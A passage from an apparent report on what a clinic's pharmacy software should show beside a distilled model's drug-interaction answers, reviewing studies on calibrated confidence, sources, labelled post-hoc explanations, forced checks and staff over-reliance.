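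The two positions agree about mazes and differ mainly on how many real tasks resemble them. Kim and colleagues' results fit Fok and Weld's claim fairly well, since a reader can check the Brazilian figures with simple arithmetic but needs outside knowledge to check a consistent explanation. Palod and colleagues' results for traces are harder to reconcile with the claim. Most participants could not solve the problems, yet traces helped them accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. They may have been able to check parts of the working, or the result may be partly due to chance.

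The disagreement matters less for the clinic than it seems, because under either account an interaction table on the same screen is better than the paragraph about platelets and the stomach. The table makes the answer easier to check, whereas a pharmacist who doubts the answer after reading the paragraph still has to open a reference book.

### What to put on the clinic's screen

These are the choices that the evidence suggests, with how far researchers have tested each:

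| Choice | Tested with people? |
|---|---|
| Match the wording to the model's confidence | Partly: Steyvers and colleagues simulated it from real responses |
| Give confidence as a record, such as "48 of 60 right" | Not in these studies |
| Provide relevant sources | Yes, with factual questions |
| Show the deciding passage without a click | Not by itself |
| Give arguments for and against the answer | Yes, in one small study |
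| Label explanations written after the answer | Not in these studies |
| Require a check before accepting | Related measures, yes; the clinic's version, no |

The screen should show a corrected score instead of the raw one. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found in preregistered tests that current models are overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks. Token probabilities and stated confidence can differ in calibration (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026), so the clinic should correct whichever one it displays. For an answer scored at 90%, the pharmacist would learn more from "48 of 60 tested answers with this score were right" than from "90%", including how small the clinic's earlier test was. The screen can also compare the corrected figure with the clinic's referral threshold and display "refer", so the pharmacist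 doesn't have to do the calculation.

The software could show the interaction table's entries for warfarin with each of the three painkillers as evidence, above any explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources higher to draw attention to them. If the software looks up every option instead of asking the student for a citation, it avoids showing only passages that favour the student's answer. The entries also have to settle which painkiller to choose. A passage about warfarin and green vegetables covers the right drug but does not help with that choice.

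If the vendor keeps the "Why?" button, the paragraph it shows needs a label such as "Another model wrote this after the answer. It does not describe how the student chose B." Palod and colleagues' participants were most likely to believe that this kind of text showed how an AI had reached its answer. The paragraph should also be short, since longer text raised confidence without improving judgement. Nobody seems to know whether users would read the label or whether reading it would change their behaviour.

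A compulsory check is most useful where an error would do serious harm, as with methotrexate, or where the table differs from the student's answer or has no entry. If the clinic required a check on every antacid question, staff would probably learn to click through it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that interfaces which force people to think before accepting advice can reduce over-reliance, though they take more effort to use. One version would have the pharmacist give an answer before seeing the student's. *Graphionale* (2026) shows participants only a rationale, without the model's recommendation, because earlier research suggests that people then reason more analytically. Chanda and colleagues propose an explicit check before someone changes their own answer, but have not tested it.

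None of these reliance experiments set out to study distilled models, and none compared people's reliance on a student with their reliance on its teacher, though some of the models used may be distilled. The closest work is *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025), in which 117 people rated explanations from four small students trained on answers and explanations from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Having the teacher criticise and revise its explanations before training improved the ratings slightly, but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in the larger student size. A vendor can therefore make a student's explanations more appealing while making its answers slightly worse. The study could not measure over-reliance because participants saw only explanations for right answers.

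The clinic could fill part of this gap itself. Its test of 100 questions produced 30 wrong answers. It can mix these with right answers in a training session, away from real patients, and record which answers staff accept with each version of the screen. Wrong answers should be about as rare in the session as they are in daily work. Half of the answers were wrong in Kim and colleagues' and Palod and colleagues' experiments, and people who see errors that often may stay more alert than a pharmacist whose student model is usually right.
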